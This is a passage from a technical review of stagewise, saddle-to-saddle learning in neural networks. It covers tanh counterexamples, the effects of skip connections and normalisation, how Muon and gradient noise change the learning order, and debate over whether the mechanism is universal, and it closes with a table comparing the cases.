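Tanh networks fail it for a different reason. Tanh is nearly linear around zero, so small weights all turn toward one direction, as in a linear network, and the neurons end up with proportional weights. But tanh neurons with proportional weights do not act as one neuron, because doubling the input does not double the output. Inputs of 1 and 2, for example, give outputs of 0.76 and 0.96. Gradient flow therefore does not preserve the proportion, and nothing steers the network toward the one-neuron saddle. In a simulation where a tanh network learned to imitate two tanh neurons, Zhang and colleagues observed an abrupt first drop in the loss but could not predict what followed.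 When they replaced tanh(z) with z·tanh(z), which is quadratic near zero, the network learned in the expected stages.

Saxe and colleagues' tanh network did learn its modes in order, but it probably behaved almost like a linear network. It had 1,000 outputs and many modes, whereas the tanh counterexample has one output. In the same single-output setting, Rawal and DeWeese found that several nonlinear features begin to emerge together.

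### Stages without a start near a saddle

The starting condition requires only that the weights be near a suitable manifold, and weights on such a manifold can be large. For example, in the two independent two-weight problems from the first section, with strengths 3 and 1, both weights of the stronger problem could start at 5 and both weights of the weaker one at 0.001. The stronger problem's initial output would then be 25 instead of 3, and the starting point would be more than 4 units from every saddle.

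The loss starts at 242.5 and starts falling immediately. By time 0.55, the stronger problem is almost solved and the loss is close to 0.5. It stays there until about time 6.9, when the weaker problem's weights have grown. The loss therefore plateaus in the middle of training but not at the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in linear networks that started with large low-rank weights plus a small random disturbance. They believe nobody had observed it before. The pattern implies that large weights alone do not rule out later stages. A network that has already learned one task could in principle learn another in steps, if enough of its units are redundant. They also conjecture that the distance to manifolds of low effective width determines how strongly a network learns features.

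### What remains to be proved

The results on stationary points and invariant manifolds are theorems and apply to deep networks. The analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. It uses approximate equations near a saddle to establish which weights grow fastest, followed by an argument that the full path must stay close to a manifold until the next saddle. That argument is incomplete because, as Zhang and colleagues note, nobody knows how close the weights must be to a manifold to reach its stationary point before they drift away.

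The current saddle alone does not always determine the next one. In diagonal linear networks, the next jump depends on totals that each coefficient has accumulated since the start of training.

In simulations, several three-layer networks and a small linear transformer also learned in stages. It is unclear which layers of a deep network would gain a unit at each stage. In a network with skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, a stage might bring a whole layer into use.

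### Skip connections and normalisation

Skip connections shorten the plateaus without removing the stages. Zhang and colleagues compared four-layer networks that had no skip connection, a skip connection over one layer, or a skip connection over two. All of them passed from saddle to saddle, and bypassing more layers made learning faster. The bypassed layers can stay near zero while the others grow, so a four-layer network that bypasses two layers behaves like a two-layer one. Under the escape laws for deep networks, its first plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, rather than as a power of one over their size. The plateaus of a network with many skip connections could therefore be far shorter than its depth suggests.

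Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activity to a standard size, should also affect the wait. If a network normalises a layer's output, shrinking that layer's weights leaves the normalised output unchanged, so small weights there should not add to the wait. The two-layer analysis does not include normalisation.

### Optimizers that skip the saddles

Almost all the theorems assume gradient flow, but developers usually train large models with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Muon combines recent gradients for each weight matrix and sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to about 1. A direction with a weak gradient therefore gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient. Muon still takes full-size steps close to a saddle, where small gradients slow gradient descent down.

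In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon without momentum, building on work by Vasudeva and colleagues. In a two-layer linear network, each mode obeys the two-weight equations with the gradients replaced by their signs. If both weights start near zero, they grow at a constant rate of 1 until their product reaches s, at time √s. All modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest finishes first. The paper has a corresponding result for linear attention, where the simplified Muon learns all the heads at once.

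Gradient noise can reverse this order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied the same simplified optimizer with gradients computed from small batches of examples. Suppose the true gradients for two modes are 3 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The sign of the noisy gradient is positive 62 per cent of the time for the stronger mode and 54 per cent for the weaker one. The average steps are therefore 0.24 and 0.08, almost exactly in the ratio 3 to 1. The noise has made the average step proportional to the gradient again. On average, each mode's learned strength u then follows

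du/dt = √u (s − u)

after a change in the unit of time. The table compares the three cases for a mode that starts at u = 10⁻⁶. Each row has its own time unit, so only times in the same row are comparable.

| Training method | Strength 3 half learned at | Strength 1 half learned at | Effect of smaller starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.49 | 6.91 | Wait grows without limit |
| Simplified Muon, exact gradients | 1.22 | 0.71 | Almost none |
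| Simplified Muon, very noisy gradients | 1.02 | 1.76 | Almost none |

With noise, the modes are again learned in order, but without plateaus. In the last row, one mode rises from 10 to 90 per cent between times 0.38 and 2.10 and the other between 0.65 and 3.63, so the two rises overlap for much of their length. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their equation does not produce the pronounced delays they saw in simulations with small batches, and suggest that real noise has structure that their model omits. Adding layers separates the modes further. With L layers, √u becomes u^(1 − 1/L). This exponent is below 1 at any finite depth, so the wait stays bounded however small the starting weights are.

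They also found that vision and language models trained with smaller batches had representations of lower effective rank. This fits a preference for simple solutions, but a low final rank does not show that the rank rose in steps.

Losing the stages can change what a network finally learns. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats through a shared hidden layer, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. SGD found a rank-four solution that also worked for the unseen pairs. The simplified Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the unseen ones. Muon used small batches here too, so small-batch noise does not always restore the preference for simple solutions.

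Learning the strongest feature first is not always better. In another experiment, images of digits contained a pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did and recognised digits better in images without it. Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

Heavy noise could also make Adam's average step proportional to the gradient, as it does for Muon. This might help explain why some small transformers trained with Adam paused at partial solutions. Jacobs and Burkholz analysed only Muon, so this is a guess.

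### Is the mechanism universal?

Kunin's and Ziyin's groups have both suggested that saddle-to-saddle learning may be universal. The strongest mathematical support is the theorem underlying the quadratic approximation that Ziyin and colleagues use for several architectures. They list 17 models, previously studied separately, that are special cases of this form.

However, the shared form covers only one of the two mechanisms that separate stages. When the weights are near zero, the output of a squared neuron contains three small factors, as does the output of a linear attention head with separate keys and queries. The quadratic term is therefore zero in both cases and cannot describe the race between units. The theorem is strong evidence that many architectures share the stages that come from data directions, but it does not cover modular addition with squared neurons or attention heads that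 switch on one at a time.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, distinguish two ways structure can emerge. In the first, saddle-to-saddle learning, individual neurons or directions switch on and combine like the parts of a clock. In the second, order emerges from the joint behaviour of very many components, as when a liquid freezes. They consider the pure saddle-to-saddle picture most applicable to early training and simple settings, but "insufficient to describe complex NN learning completely". They expect the two kinds of emergence to mix in larger networks.

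Their main example is grokking. Kumar and colleagues studied modular addition with less extreme starting weights, where the sudden improvement resembles a phase transition involving many neurons, and no single neuron jumps. The same task can therefore produce a sudden change through two different mechanisms, and an observer can't tell which is at work from the jump in performance alone.

This example limits the theory's scope but does not contradict the theorems, which concern networks that start near a saddle or an invariant manifold. Grokking may also have more than one cause. Montanari and Wang's explanation, covered in the section on staircase functions, does involve leaving a plateau along a direction in which the loss curves downward.

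Greenspan and colleagues also cite evidence from Hoogland and colleagues that text transformers show approximate saddle-to-saddle structure early in training, and they expect insights from the simple setting to partly carry over. Zhang and colleagues don't expect stages everywhere either, since they list conditions under which the stages disappear. The two groups disagree mainly about how often large networks meet those conditions, which nobody has measured.

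### The cases compared

| Case | Added at each stage | What separates the stages | What is proved | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer linear networks | One mode | Gaps between singular values, with small starting weights | The whole sequence, for whitened inputs and certain starts | Drops in the loss, after the weights have already turned toward the right directions |
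| Deeper linear networks | One rank | The same gaps, with longer waits | The first departure, for random starts | A new large singular value in every layer, but no single neuron switching on |
| Diagonal linear networks | Usually one coefficient, sometimes while others switch off | The time each accumulated slope takes to reach a threshold | Every saddle and jump time, as the starting weights shrink to zero | Smooth progress in the weights that makes the next jump predictable |
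| Modular addition | A group of neurons with one frequency | Strengths of the frequencies, and head starts between neurons | The best direction for a neuron and the loss levels, but not the path | Drops in the loss as groups of neurons grow |
| Staircase functions | Dependence on new inputs | How many new inputs the network must find together | Total learning time for some targets, with modified training | Growing weights on relevant inputs while the loss is flat |
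| Attention models | A head, a rank or a longer context | Data strengths, head starts and how the weights are arranged | Every stage for diagonal weights, under assumptions; otherwise parts of the sequence | Changing attention patterns, with one drop or several for the same ability |
| Deep nonlinear networks | A nearly linear or low-rank function first; later additions are uncertain | For the first wait, the number of layers that start small | The first escape time for smooth networks, and a low-rank bias for ReLU | A long plateau, then a drop that may combine several features |
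| Networks with very many features | One feature, or many in parallel | Whether the gaps are longer than the rises | Power laws for both separate and merged steps | A smooth loss curve in either case |
| Ordinary vision and language models | Embedding dimensions, induction heads or grammatical skills | Not established | Nothing about the full networks | Steps in eigenvalues, a bump in the loss, or changes that appear only after splitting the loss |
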